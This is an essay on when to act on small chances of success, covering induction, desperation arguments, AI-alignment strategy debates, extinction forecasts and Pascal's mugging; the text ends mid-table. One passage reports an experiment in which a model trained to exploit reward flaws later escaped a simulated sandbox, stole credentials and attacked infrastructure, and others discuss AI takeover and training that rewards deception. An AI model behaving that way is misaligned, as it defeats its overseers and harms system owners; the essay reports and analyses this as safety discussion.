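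Another defence is that improvements add up. Ten doublings of the odds take a cause from a 0.1 per cent chance of success to just over 50 per cent. The tenth adds almost 17 percentage points and the first only a tenth of a point, but it may seem unfair to give the last team nearly all the credit when its work would have achieved little without the others. If the other nine doublings are coming anyway, 0.1 per cent is the wrong starting point for judging the first team's work. Without that team, the cause would reach 34 per cent, so the first team also adds almost 17 points. If nobody else is going to do anything, it adds a tenth of a point. A team therefore has to forecast what other people will do to work out how much it adds, even if it measures progress in doublings instead of percentage points.

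### "If anything works, this does"

The railway committee needed estimates of s and d because a failed campaign would leave it £3,000 worse off. Some arguments for acting on a small chance don't use numbers.

Hans Reichenbach, a German-born philosopher of science, defended *induction*, the practice of expecting cases we haven't seen to resemble those we have. David Hume had argued in the eighteenth century that nobody could justify this practice. Logic does not guarantee that the future will resemble the past, and anyone who argues that induction will keep working because it has worked so far is already relying on induction. In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, Reichenbach accepts both points but denies that justifying induction requires showing that it will succeed. He imagines a doctor who tells a gravely ill man that she doesn't know whether an operation will save him, but that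 if there is any remedy, it is an operation. Reichenbach thinks this is reason enough to operate.

He applies the idea to induction by defining induction's aim as finding the value towards which a frequency settles in the long run. Suppose someone records whether each day is rainy, and the share of rainy days settles towards 30 per cent. If she always predicts that the long-run share will equal the share so far, her prediction must eventually come as close to 30 per cent as she likes and stay that close, because that is what "settles" means. If the share never settles, no method can find a long-run value, because none exists. Her method will therefore succeed if any method can.

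This guarantee is limited, since she cannot tell from it how many years of records she will need. Other methods have the same guarantee. Reichenbach notes that she could add a correction to each prediction and still reach the same value, as long as the correction shrank to zero. Briesen's *In Defence of Science*, a recent defence of Reichenbach, describes the aim as proving that induction is optimal, meaning that it is never worse than the alternatives and may be better. A method can be optimal in this sense without being reliable.

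The British philosopher Crispin Wright gives a simpler example in *On Epistemic Entitlement* (2004), a pair of papers by him and Martin Davies. Robinson Crusoe is starving on his island and has failed to find any animals or fish. Brightly coloured fruits are plentiful, but he doesn't recognise any of them, and the seabirds leave them alone. He has no reason to believe that they are safe. If they are edible, he will survive only by eating them. If they are not, eating them will do no good and may do harm, but Wright assumes that Crusoe considers no harm from the fruit worse than starvation. Eating is then what game theorists call a *dominant strategy*, because it turns out at least as well as the alternative in every possible case and better in some.

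Wright's assumption about harm means that the cost c is zero, so any positive value of s × d, however small, justifies the effort. Few real causes meet this condition. Reichenbach's doctor has not given the patient enough reason to have the operation if the patient could live three more years without it and might die during it. "If there is any remedy, it is an operation" is also a strong claim, and somebody has to know that it is true. Reichenbach admits that the doctor's confidence in it comes from experience with other patients. A villager who says that the railway's only hope is to sue the minister also needs evidence that nothing else would help.

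Wright asks a similar question about Reichenbach's argument. If nature has no lasting regularities, how can we be sure in advance that no other method would predict better than induction? The usual reply is that a clairvoyant's continued success would itself be a regularity, so by induction we should start listening to her. That gives us a reason to expect induction to eventually predict as well as she does, but she might do much better in the meantime.

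### Acting, trusting and believing

Crusoe may eat the fruit without believing that it is edible. Wright would say that he *accepts* that it is edible. So far, accepting a claim has meant taking it as a premise in planning, but Wright uses the word more narrowly. In his sense, a person is entitled to accept a claim in a particular situation if he has no sufficient reason to believe that it is untrue, and if acting as though he had a justified belief in it is a dominant strategy for his purposes there. If Crusoe had good evidence that the fruit was poisonous, eating it might still be rational, but Wright would no longer say that he accepted that it was edible. Most people who work for a nearly hopeless cause likewise have good evidence that it will fail. The argument can justify their work without entitling them, in Wright's sense, to accept that they will win.

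Wright discusses another case, which he credits to Stephen Schiffer, to show how little an action may imply about a person's attitude. An insurance company at an airport offers a passenger free cover for her flight. She has nothing to lose by taking it, and her heirs will benefit if the plane crashes. But in taking it she doesn't accept that the plane will crash, since she wouldn't board if she believed that.

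Wright thinks induction requires more than acting on an assumption. A person who looks out of the window can rationally come to believe that it is snowing only if she trusts her eyes, rather than keeping an open mind about whether they work. Likewise, anyone who forms beliefs about the future by induction has to trust that the world is regular enough for induction to work. Wright holds that this trust can be rational with little or no evidence. Crusoe only has to eat, and the railway committee only has to print leaflets and write letters, so neither needs this kind of trust.

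Other philosophers doubt that the argument supports even trust. Jenkins (2007), in *Entitlement and rationality*, examines several ways of showing that it can be *epistemically* rational to accept a claim because one's inquiries depend on it, and concludes that none succeeds. Moretti, in *Problems for Wright's entitlement theory*, raises doubts about the entitlement that Wright bases on dominant strategies. These criticisms don't affect Crusoe's practical reason to eat, because the dispute is about whether such a reason could ever count in favour of the truth of anything.

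Reichenbach accepted that his argument did not justify belief. As philosophers, he wrote, we know that belief in the success of induction "is not justifiable", but as sociologists we may be glad that people have it, since many would not act without it. He saw no reason to talk anyone out of the belief, because it leads to the same actions that his argument recommends. That is reasonable for induction, but in a nearly hopeless cause a believer and a realist will often act differently. A villager who is sure that the line will survive won't help to plan a replacement bus, and he may spend his savings on a house near the station.

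Sometimes a person cannot separate the action from the belief. *Going For Broke* (2010), a conference paper on "desperation arguments", compares a bridge player with an alcoholic who joins Alcoholics Anonymous as a last resort. The bridge player can win only if the player to her right holds a certain king. The bidding suggests that the king is on her left, but she plays as if it were on her right, while believing that it probably isn't. The alcoholic has never believed in God, but the programme requires her to surrender her life to a higher power, and she cannot do that while privately doubting that one exists. If belief is itself the treatment, an argument for taking the treatment is also an argument for believing. She therefore has the same difficulty as Pascal's critic, although by her own account she did come to believe.

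### When trying makes things worse

If a failed campaign does damage beyond the £3,000 it costs, the cases in which the minister has signed no longer cancel out. Suppose the campaign has a 10 per cent chance of annoying the minister so much that he withdraws a bus subsidy worth £50,000. The expected harm is £5,000, which raises the campaign's total expected cost to £8,000, more than its expected benefit of £5,000.

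*Going For Broke* uses games to show that the answer depends on whether the size of a loss matters. An ice hockey team that is a goal down near the end may replace its goalkeeper with a sixth attacker. This raises its chance of scoring, but raises its chance of letting in another goal even more. The risk is worth taking because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. In some forms of bridge, however, every lost trick counts. Suppose a player will score 620 points if she makes her contract, lose 100 if she falls one trick short and lose 200 if she falls two short. She can play safe and fall one short, or gamble on the king, which makes the contract if she is right and leaves her two short if she is wrong. With a 10 per cent chance of being right, the gamble has an expected score of 0.1 × 620 − 0.9 × 200 = −118, which is worse than the −100 from playing safe. She should give up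 on the contract even though the gamble is her only chance of making it. If the chance were 15 per cent, the expected score would be −77, and she should gamble.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* takes its advice from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, where a player who is far behind does best to stop limiting her losses and play for whatever cards could still win. Its author warns that this does not excuse reckless or violent plans, most of which would not work. One reader replies that it is much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem. If so, people judging a desperate plan they have not examined closely probably need to allow more for harm than for unexpected success.

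People also tend to overlook what they could do if they stopped trying. A town that stops lobbying against a dam can use the time to move its archive and graves to higher ground. A patient who stops treatment can turn to *palliation*, which aims at comfort instead of a cure. These benefits come mostly in the cases where the main effort would have failed, the same cases that seemed to cancel out.

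A woman expects to live for six months without treatment. Treatment would give her a 2 per cent chance of five extra years, an expected gain of 1.2 months. It would also take up four of her six months, and she values a month of treatment at half a month at home, so she would lose the equivalent of two months at home. By her own values she should refuse, even if the treatment is free and she has nothing else planned. If the hospital can control her symptoms well enough to make a month of treatment worth three quarters of a month at home, the loss falls to one month, and she should accept.

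## May one plan only for the cases in which success is possible?

Someone who decides that a long shot is worth the effort still has to choose a plan, and may be tempted to plan as if it will succeed. An argument for doing this came up in the dispute over *AI alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, even when the systems are far more capable than the developers. Suppose a researcher's colleagues tell him that his scheme for solving the problem almost certainly won't work. He answers that if they are right, everybody will die anyway, so he should act as if the scheme will work.

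In "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky has an imaginary questioner make this argument. The questioner also argues, more technically, that all of humanity's expected value lies in the cases where his scheme turns out to be feasible, so only those cases should affect his decision. Yudkowsky rejects both versions.

Yudkowsky posted the essay on 1 April 2022, and its title announced death with dignity as the new strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Near the end, the questioner asks whether it is all an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!", then calls it a preview of what he might need to say if things ever got that desperate, and tells the questioner to decide by working out what is true. The arguments were almost certainly serious. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish reports that he had heard Yudkowsky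 say basically all of it on other days, and guesses that only the "MIRI announces" part was a joke. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) seriously gives much the same advice, that it would be a mistake to give up but also a mistake to start "piling on optimistic assumptions".

### Which cases can a planner ignore?

Three people survive a plane crash in snowy mountains. They have some spare red jackets, which they could spread on the snow or leave in the wreck. A search plane probably won't come this way. But if none comes, it makes no difference where the jackets are, so the survivors can decide as though one will come, and spread them out. They don't have to believe that it will. If they need the jackets to keep warm, the reasoning fails, because they will be colder on all the days when no plane comes. It would also be a mistake to eat all the food on the first evening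 on the assumption that rescue will arrive in the morning.

In general, if p is the probability of the hopeful case, the expected advantage of one plan over another is

p × (advantage in the hopeful case) + (1 − p) × (advantage in the other cases)

A planner can ignore the cases in which success is impossible if the second term is zero, meaning that the two plans do equally well in those cases after counting time, money and side effects. The same plan is then better for any p above zero. She also doesn't need to estimate p if one plan is a dominant strategy, as eating the fruit was for Crusoe. If a plan is better in the hopeful case but worse in the others, she needs to know how probable the hopeful case is.

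Now suppose one of the survivors thinks there may be a hut in the next valley, and puts the chance at 2 per cent. If they stay by the wreck, which is easy to see from the air, they have a 3 per cent chance of rescue. Walking would change that as follows:

| | There is a hut (2 per cent) | There is no hut (98 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay by the wreck** | 3 per cent | 3 per cent |
| **Walk to the next valley** | 53 per cent | 1 per cent |

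He argues that they will almost certainly die if there is no hut, so they should assume there is one and start walking. But walking raises their chance of rescue by 50 percentage points in the 2 per cent of cases where there is a hut, and lowers it by 2 points in the other 98 per cent. The net effect is 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.02 = −0.0096, so their overall chance of rescue falls from 3 per cent to about 2.

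He would be right if they had less to lose. Suppose nobody knows that the plane is missing, and the chance of rescue at the wreck is only 0.5 per cent. Even if walking gave up all of that chance, the net gain would be 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.005, or 0.51 percentage points. So the argument works only if "we are lost anyway", a claim about the chance of success without the scheme, is very nearly true.

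The AI researcher will find that hard to show. If he gives his own scheme a 2 per cent chance because the experts who reject it might be wrong, he must admit that they might also be wrong about other people's schemes. The chances of all those schemes belong in the column he wants to ignore.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky's most basic objection is that the cases in which humanity survives don't look the way the researcher imagines. He expects that if people survive, it will be because they kept working on the problem as it really appeared to them, until something unexpected turned up and they had the resources and the sanity to use it. It is much less likely that one person's favourite scheme will turn out to work. Suppose the scheme has a 0.5 per cent chance of saving humanity and everything else put together has a 2 per cent chance. Then even if humanity survives, there is only a one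 in five chance that the scheme was the reason. Someone who insists on planning only for survival should still spend most of his time on ways of surviving that don't involve his scheme. (Nobody has a sample of civilisations that survived this problem, so Yudkowsky's picture of what they do is a judgement and not a finding.)

He also objects that people don't stop at one *convenient assumption*, an improbable claim that they adopt for planning because their plan fails without it. When they meet another unpleasant possibility, they say that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume that it isn't. A researcher might assume that AI progress will slow down for ten years, that the leading companies will share their safety work, that his theory will still apply to systems much cleverer than today's, that governments will enforce its use and that nobody will build a dangerous system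 in secret. If each assumption has a 20 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.2⁵, or 0.032 per cent. A plan that helps only when all five are true would have to raise the chance of success in that case by more than 31 percentage points to beat a plan that raises it by a hundredth of a percentage point in every case.

The assumptions may not be independent. A government that enforces one safety rule, for example, is more likely to enforce another. If the first assumption has a 20 per cent chance, and each later one has a 60 per cent chance given those before it, the chance that all five hold is about 2.6 per cent, some eighty times higher than if each had an independent 20 per cent chance. To judge how far he has moved from reality, a planner therefore has to ask how likely each assumption is *given the ones he has already made*. According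 to Yudkowsky, most people who reason this way don't even count their assumptions. He adds that if expected value ever justified risking everything on an improbable assumption, you would get to make only one. But the number of assumptions matters less than their joint probability. Two assumptions that are each 90 per cent likely lower it far less than a single one at 2 per cent.

Yudkowsky also replies that most schemes that look workable aren't. If a scheme seemed to him certain to succeed in theory, he would give it perhaps a 50 per cent chance in practice, and if it seemed to have a 40 per cent chance, he would put its real chance at zero. He compares alignment to computer security and to building rocket prototypes, where a fundamental mistake usually makes the rocket explode early. This discount is much steeper than the one for doubting the biologist's argument about the frogs, but unnoticed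 obstacles could explain much of it. If a scheme has ten obstacles that its inventor hasn't noticed, and an 80 per cent chance of getting past each, its chance of getting past them all is about 11 per cent, which turns an apparent 40 per cent into about 4. That is still above zero, and Yudkowsky gives no data for his figures. In the mountain example, the survivors may realise that they would probably miss the hut in the snow. If walking therefore adds 10 points instead of 50 when the hut exists, the expected loss from walking grows from 0.96 to 1.76 points.

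His last objection is that desperate schemes are usually harmful. The people who think of them tend to dismiss criticism with "if not, we're all doomed anyway", so they are the least likely to have looked for side effects. Even a harmless scheme takes money and staff away from work that might help if an unexpected opportunity came up. The questioner suggests lying about how much hope there is, to keep people calm and bring in resources. Yudkowsky replies that if good people lied, nobody could rely on what they said, and they could no longer coordinate with anyone. Supporters who had been told that all was well would be hard to win back when their help was suddenly needed.

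These objections leave room for gambles by people who have nothing to lose. But Yudkowsky can't consistently put humanity in that position, because his warnings about harm and wasted resources make sense only if humanity has some other chance of survival that it could lose. In the essay he writes the chance of survival as "0%", but he plainly means a small chance worth protecting.

### Outs, and steps that every success needs

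Ladish prefers to call Yudkowsky's strategy "playing to your outs". In *Magic: The Gathering*, an *out* is a card that could still save a losing player. Real life has no fixed deck of cards, so playing to one's outs may mean spending most of one's time looking for them, such as new lines of research, unusually talented people or policies that would give people more time. Ladish does not mean that people should pick an unlikely scheme and assume it will work.

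One might object that an out is just a convenient assumption. Ladish answers by distinguishing assumptions that are merely comfortable from things that have to work if humanity is to avoid extinction. He expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and thinks it legitimate to work on one of them even if the others will probably not come together in time.

Suppose that ridding a country at war of a disease requires an effective vaccine, boxes that keep it cold for a week and a long ceasefire, and that each has an independent 10 per cent chance. The overall chance of success is one in a thousand. An engineer designing the boxes can assume that the vaccine will work and the ceasefire will hold, because if either fails, it won't matter how good the boxes are. If she raises the chance of good boxes from 10 to 20 per cent, she doubles the overall chance to two in a thousand.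 But she can't assume this when she decides whether to take the job. She would spend a year on the boxes even if the war went on, so she needs to consider the real chances of a vaccine and a ceasefire.

The distinction depends on whether success is possible without the thing in question. If nobody can wipe out the disease without cold storage, work on cold storage helps in every case where success is possible. If the vaccine might also be made as a tablet that keeps at room temperature, cold storage is only one route among several, and a planner who assumes that success depends on it will neglect the tablet.

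Several readers of Ladish's post thought that people would make this mistake. A *Magic* player knows what is in her deck, but nobody has a list of the ways in which humanity might survive. One reader warned people not to assume that the outs they know of are a large share of those that exist. Suppose researchers know of one route to survival, with a 1 per cent chance, and routes that nobody has thought of have a 3 per cent chance together. A crash programme doubles the chance of the known route, but halves the chance of the others by taking their money and staff. Researchers who counted only the known route would believe that they had doubled humanity's chances, when the total had fallen from 4 per cent to 3.5.

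People who don't know their outs may do better to prepare generally than to bet on any one of them. Another reader compared general preparation to tidying a computer program when you don't know where the bugs are. A third worried that a hundred people who each played to their own outs would work at cross-purposes. Ladish replied that he didn't currently know of any outs, and was working on things that outs might require while hoping that somebody would find some. That is close to the general preparation his critics wanted, so the disagreement may be mostly about what other people would do when they hear the slogan.

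The slogans also differ in their effect on morale. "Dying with dignity" makes Ladish think of terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. A popular comment on Yudkowsky's essay called the attitude "tantamount to giving up", and its writer doubted that he would fight nearly as hard for dignity as for a future he wanted. Another writer compared humanity to someone whose mother is starving in a professionally secured vault. That person should look for a way to get her out, because looking only for a dignified attempt means searching less hard and perhaps missing a plan that works. Ladish mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail.

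But one reader wrote that the essay had finally convinced him to try to solve alignment, because it made him realise that nobody knew what to do. A co-worker of Yudkowsky's advised people to try different attitudes and keep whichever worked for them. These comments show that people react differently, but they come from a few self-selected readers, so they don't show which reaction is more common.

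### Whether the odds were ever that low

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, disputes the starting point in *Success without dignity* (2023). He argues that humanity has a better than 10 per cent chance of avoiding an AI takeover even in a "minimal-dignity" future, in which the groups worried about AI risk hardly grow and make no surprising discoveries. His estimate covers only takeover, and he notes that AI brings other risks.

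Karnofsky's hopeful story has two stages. In the first, companies build AI systems roughly as capable as people, and keeping them safe turns out to be fairly easy. Developers might manage it with measures already known, such as training some AIs to report dangerous behaviour in others or provoking a system to find its faults. In the second, large numbers of safe systems help people to do further safety research, detect dangerous projects and persuade governments to act. He grants that many readers will find the picture vague and wishful, and that they may be right.

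Karnofsky considers three main objections: AI might become far more capable than people too quickly for the first stage to help, even human-level systems might develop ambitious aims of their own, and a few dangerous systems might do catastrophic damage even if safe ones outnumber them. He thinks each is plausible but less than 50 per cent likely to be correct. This doesn't make success likely overall. If each objection had a 40 per cent chance of being correct and they were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.6³, or about 22 per cent. That would be enough for Karnofsky, who claims only that the chance of success is above 10 per cent.

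Part of Karnofsky's case is weaker now than it was in 2023. At that time, the most capable models had received only a little *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by rewarding it for results. He thought this was a good sign, because such training can reward deception if the people or programs judging the results make mistakes, and he guessed that the situation would get worse. Developers now rely on reinforcement learning much more. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model trained in an environment where it could exploit flaws in the reward system. In later tests, the model broke out of a simulated sandbox, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure. This controlled test doesn't show that ordinary training produces such behaviour, but Karnofsky said his first stage would have to avoid this sort of failure.

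If Karnofsky's estimate is roughly right, people should plan differently. Those who think only a miracle can save humanity tend to conclude that nothing matters except buying time and finding brilliant researchers. Karnofsky thinks many ordinary things also help, including security work, technical standards and a good reputation with regulators. He suspects that the other view appeals to people who would rather do research than deal with public relations. He compares society's likely response to AI with a mosquito net full of holes, which may still prevent malaria. A higher initial chance of success also makes desperate schemes worse, because they could destroy a larger chance.

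### From solving alignment to stopping AI

MIRI kept its low estimate of the chance that researchers would solve alignment in time, but changed its plan. According to the 2024 update, its leaders had already judged that the research push they began in 2017 had largely failed. In 2023 the public and policymakers took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected, so it decided to put more effort into an international agreement to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. MIRI's *Communications Strategy* (May 2024) called persuading governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems "the most viable path".

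In the update, MIRI calls policy work "very unlikely to save us" and chooses it because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. MIRI is therefore not replacing one convenient assumption with another, even though a worldwide agreement is also improbable. A planner can compare the chances of several bad options without pretending that any of them is good. MIRI also supported building an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later, which would be useful even if governments refused to stop anything now.

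The new plan could do harm if MIRI turned out to be wrong. One critic worried that if MIRI concentrated on telling people that alignment was hard, and researchers then made progress, or seemed to, MIRI would lose the credibility it needed to warn about other dangers. Another estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and thought this was too little evidence to call the problem hopeless. This critic feared that the mood of hopelessness would discourage others from trying. Lisa Thiergart, who contributed to the update, recorded her dissent in it, arguing that MIRI should keep a substantial focus on research.

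*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares, states the pessimistic view as a conditional. Its claim is about what happens if someone builds *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any human, with anything like current methods. The risk of extinction from superintelligence is therefore

P(extinction) = P(extinction | someone builds it) × P(someone builds it)

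If, to use illustrative figures that are not the authors', there were an 80 per cent chance that somebody builds it and a 95 per cent chance that everyone dies if somebody does, the overall risk would be 76 per cent. If an international ban cut the chance that anybody builds it to 40 per cent, the risk would fall to 38 per cent, even though building it would be just as deadly. A reader who accepts the title can therefore still think that humanity will probably survive.

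The book's last two chapters are called "Shut It Down" and "Where There's Life, There's Hope". In the Carnegie Endowment podcast episode *Will AI Kill Us All?*, Bateman and Soares (2025) discuss how the United States, China and other countries could band together to stop superintelligence. *Are you just pessimistic?*, on the book's website, adds that humanity can "hit the brakes", and with much more time might even put itself in a good position to build superintelligence safely.

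Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Karnofsky about what would happen if nobody slowed or stopped AI development, and each side thinks the other's view depends on an unusually specific outcome. On the website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare stories in which superintelligence turns out well to a prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. They say anyone can invent hundreds of ways for that to happen, but it won't happen unless something powerful is steering towards it. Karnofsky says that an AI takeover is also "a pretty specific event", so people should assume that luck might be enough until someone shows otherwise. The answer depends on whether AI systems will pursue goals of their own strongly enough to push the world towards takeover, and on how well developers can choose those goals, so counting stories can't settle it. The case for a ban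 is less sensitive to the answer, because Yudkowsky and Soares say that even a fifty-fifty chance of extinction would be more than enough to justify an aggressive international response.

### The extinction probabilities of 2026

In early September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He was responding to the resignation of his colleague Jacob Coxon, who had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to build self-improving superintelligence. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low, but said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Financial Express notes that the figure was his own, not Anthropic's. Some later accounts were less careful, and L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise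 l'humanité* attributes the figure to Coxon.

Critics objected to giving any number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that the public takes such a figure for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reposted a 2024 Normal Tech essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, in which they complain that these probabilities "launder vague intuitions" into something that looks like measurement. They object that nobody has a tested method for this question, but they don't oppose forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a forecasting project. Tim Harford, in the *Financial Times*, quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10 per cent "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really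 knows how to give a sensible estimate".

Published estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. In 2023, a group of nine forecasters mentioned in the Irish Times gave a 30.5 per cent chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. In a study of 89 superforecasters and other experts, the estimated chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 10 per cent, while a quarter said 1 per cent or less and another quarter 25 per cent or more. Harford reports that AI systems making forecasts for a newer project put the chance that AI will kill about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5 per cent.

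These forecasts cover different events and periods, so one can't simply average them, but on nearly all of them survival is more likely than not. About three quarters of the researchers in the 2024 survey gave humanity at least a 75 per cent chance of avoiding both extinction and extreme disempowerment. Hubinger gave only a lower limit for the risk, so his own estimate might be well above 10 per cent. If it is near 10 per cent, he thinks humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through the decade. If the numbers are unreliable, as the critics say, that is also a reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain of doom.

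So most people who quote these figures can't use the argument that we are lost anyway. With a 90 per cent chance of survival, a reckless scheme puts far more at risk than it could at 0.5 per cent. The figures also don't show that humanity will survive without further effort. One of Hanania's readers points out that optimistic forecasters may be counting on governments to ban or restrict the technology. If so, their optimism depends on people continuing to work for restrictions.

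The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives a reason to act that doesn't require the situation to be desperate. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematicians working on AI safety, although he doesn't know how worried he ought to be. He writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. This assumes a cut of 0.1 percentage points in a world of more than eight billion people. If he meant a cut of a thousandth in a 10 per cent risk, the figure would be about 800,000. Either calculation depends on how much mathematicians can contribute, which nobody has measured.

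One can also plan only for the case in which everyone dies. The Irish Times column, which moves Hubinger's deadline forward to 2030, jokes about breaking open the piggy bank because there seems little point in investing in a pension. If the chance of extinction before retirement is 10 per cent, the expected value of a pension falls by about a tenth. Someone who stops saving altogether has planned only for that 10 per cent, and has a 90 per cent chance of reaching retirement short of money.

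## How small a chance is too small to act on?

The railway committee's rule was to campaign if the added chance of saving the line, multiplied by the line's value, came to more than the cost. That rule sets no lower limit on the chance, so a valuable enough prize makes the effort worthwhile however small the chance is. Many philosophers conclude that something must be wrong with the rule.

### Pascal's mugging

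Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun. He asks Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway, in return for ten times its contents the next day. Pascal declines. The mugger then claims to have magical powers, and asks how likely it is that he will use them to keep any promise he makes that night. Pascal thinks one in 10 quadrillion. The ten livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain, in happy days, is

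1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion − 1 = 99

Pascal can find no flaw in the arithmetic, and he hands over the wallet.

Pascal may have given in too easily. He had earlier put the chance of getting back 100 livres at one in a thousand, and the chance of getting back 20,000 much lower. Baumann (2009) notes in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger does not object to this reasoning. If Pascal's credence in a promise of N happy days is always below 1/N, then no such promise is worth his wallet.

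Yudkowsky had already given a reason to think that our doubt about a promise can't always grow as fast as the amount promised. He named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a stranger threatens to kill 3^^^^3 people unless he gets five dollars. In this notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion. Adding an arrow gives 3^^^3, which is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7.6 trillion threes, and the stranger's number has another arrow still. One common formal version of Occam's razor gives a hypothesis a lower probability the longer its shortest description is. An extra arrow adds only one character to the description, so it lowers the probability slightly but raises the number of victims enormously.

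Some readers replied that the stranger might be just as likely to kill the people if he *does* get the money, so the two possibilities cancel. Another reader answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. If this makes the killing even slightly more likely when the stranger isn't paid, that difference, multiplied by 3^^^^3 lives, still outweighs everything else. Yudkowsky wrote that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than pay, but he could not identify the faulty step. He could not give the stranger's claim a probability of zero either, because that would break Cromwell's rule.

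### How unbounded value leads to fanaticism

The same problem arises without a mugger. In Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism*, Charity A saves one life for certain. Charity B has a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people, and Charity C has a 0.1 per cent chance of saving 10,000, so each saves ten people in expectation. The series continues in this way to Charity Z, which has a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people. A donor who maximises expected value should give to Z rather than A and let the one person die.

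*Fanaticism* is the view that any tiny chance of a large enough good is better than a certain modest good. It follows from maximising expected value if value has no upper limit. If the certain good is worth v, a chance p of a good worth V has a higher expected value whenever p × V is more than v, which means V must be more than v/p. If v is 1,000 lives and p is one in a trillion, V must be more than 10¹⁵ lives. Such a V exists if every life saved adds as much value as the last. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, also states the view for harms: for every bad outcome, there is a tiny chance of an extreme disaster that is even worse.

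The best-known defence is the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism*. In his example, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy minds to exist in the far future. Wilkinson grants that choosing the research seems wrong, but he distrusts our intuitions about small chances. In one study he cites, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. If people wrongly ignore 1 per cent, he argues, their wish to ignore much smaller chances is little evidence that we should. But the arguments for fanaticism rely on intuitions about enormous numbers of lives, which people are also bad at imagining.

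### The devil's offers

The simplest of these arguments uses a chain of trades. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying man with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives him ten years with probability 0.999. The man accepts, and the devil then offers him 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each new offer multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

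| Trades accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9 per cent |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99 per cent |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50 per cent |
| 6,904 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁴ | 0.1 per cent |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks like a bargain. After 50,000 of them the man will almost certainly die that night.

If he thinks he was right to take every offer, he is what Beckstead and Thomas call *reckless*, which is nearly the same as fanatical. He has to give up the belief that a certain good is better than a practically worthless ticket.

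Most people would probably like to stop after about ten trades. But wherever the man stops, he turns down ten times as many years to avoid a 0.1 per cent cut in his chances. The devil could instead offer him a trillion times as many years, so to avoid recklessness the man must at some point hold that *no* increase in the prize would make up for the cut. Beckstead and Thomas call this *timid*. He then has to reject what Kosonen calls Anti-Timidity, the principle that a large enough increase in the prize can make up for any tiny decrease in its probability.

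He could also say that each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. He then gives up *transitivity*, the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone who prefers the first ticket to the last should be willing to pay a little to swap back, after which the devil can start again. Gustafsson (2022) uses the term *money pump* for a series of trades like this, which leaves a person with what she had at the start, minus some money.

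### What it costs to refuse

Wilkinson concedes that a reader may find it easier to give up Anti-Timidity than to accept fanaticism, so he offers further arguments. Suppose a woman thinks that no prize, however large, would make a one-in-a-billion chance better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. If she thinks a large enough prize would make that chance better than saving *one* life for certain, she must reverse her ranking when the lives in both options are multiplied by 1,000, even though the probabilities and the ratio of lives stay the same. If she instead thinks that no prize would make the chance better than even the smallest certain benefit, then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there must be two almost equal probabilities such that no prize at the lower one is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

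Kosonen sets out an argument that does not mention expected value at all. A small version shows how it works. Programme Safe saves one life for certain, and Programme Risky has a 2 per cent chance of saving 99. On a distant planet, which the donor cannot affect, another rescue is under way. It has a 2 per cent chance of saving nobody, and a 1 per cent chance of saving each number of people from 1 to 98. It happens to fail completely in exactly the cases in which Risky succeeds. The total number of lives saved on both planets is then as follows:

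| Total lives saved | Chance if the donor picks Safe | Chance if she picks Risky |
|---|---|---|
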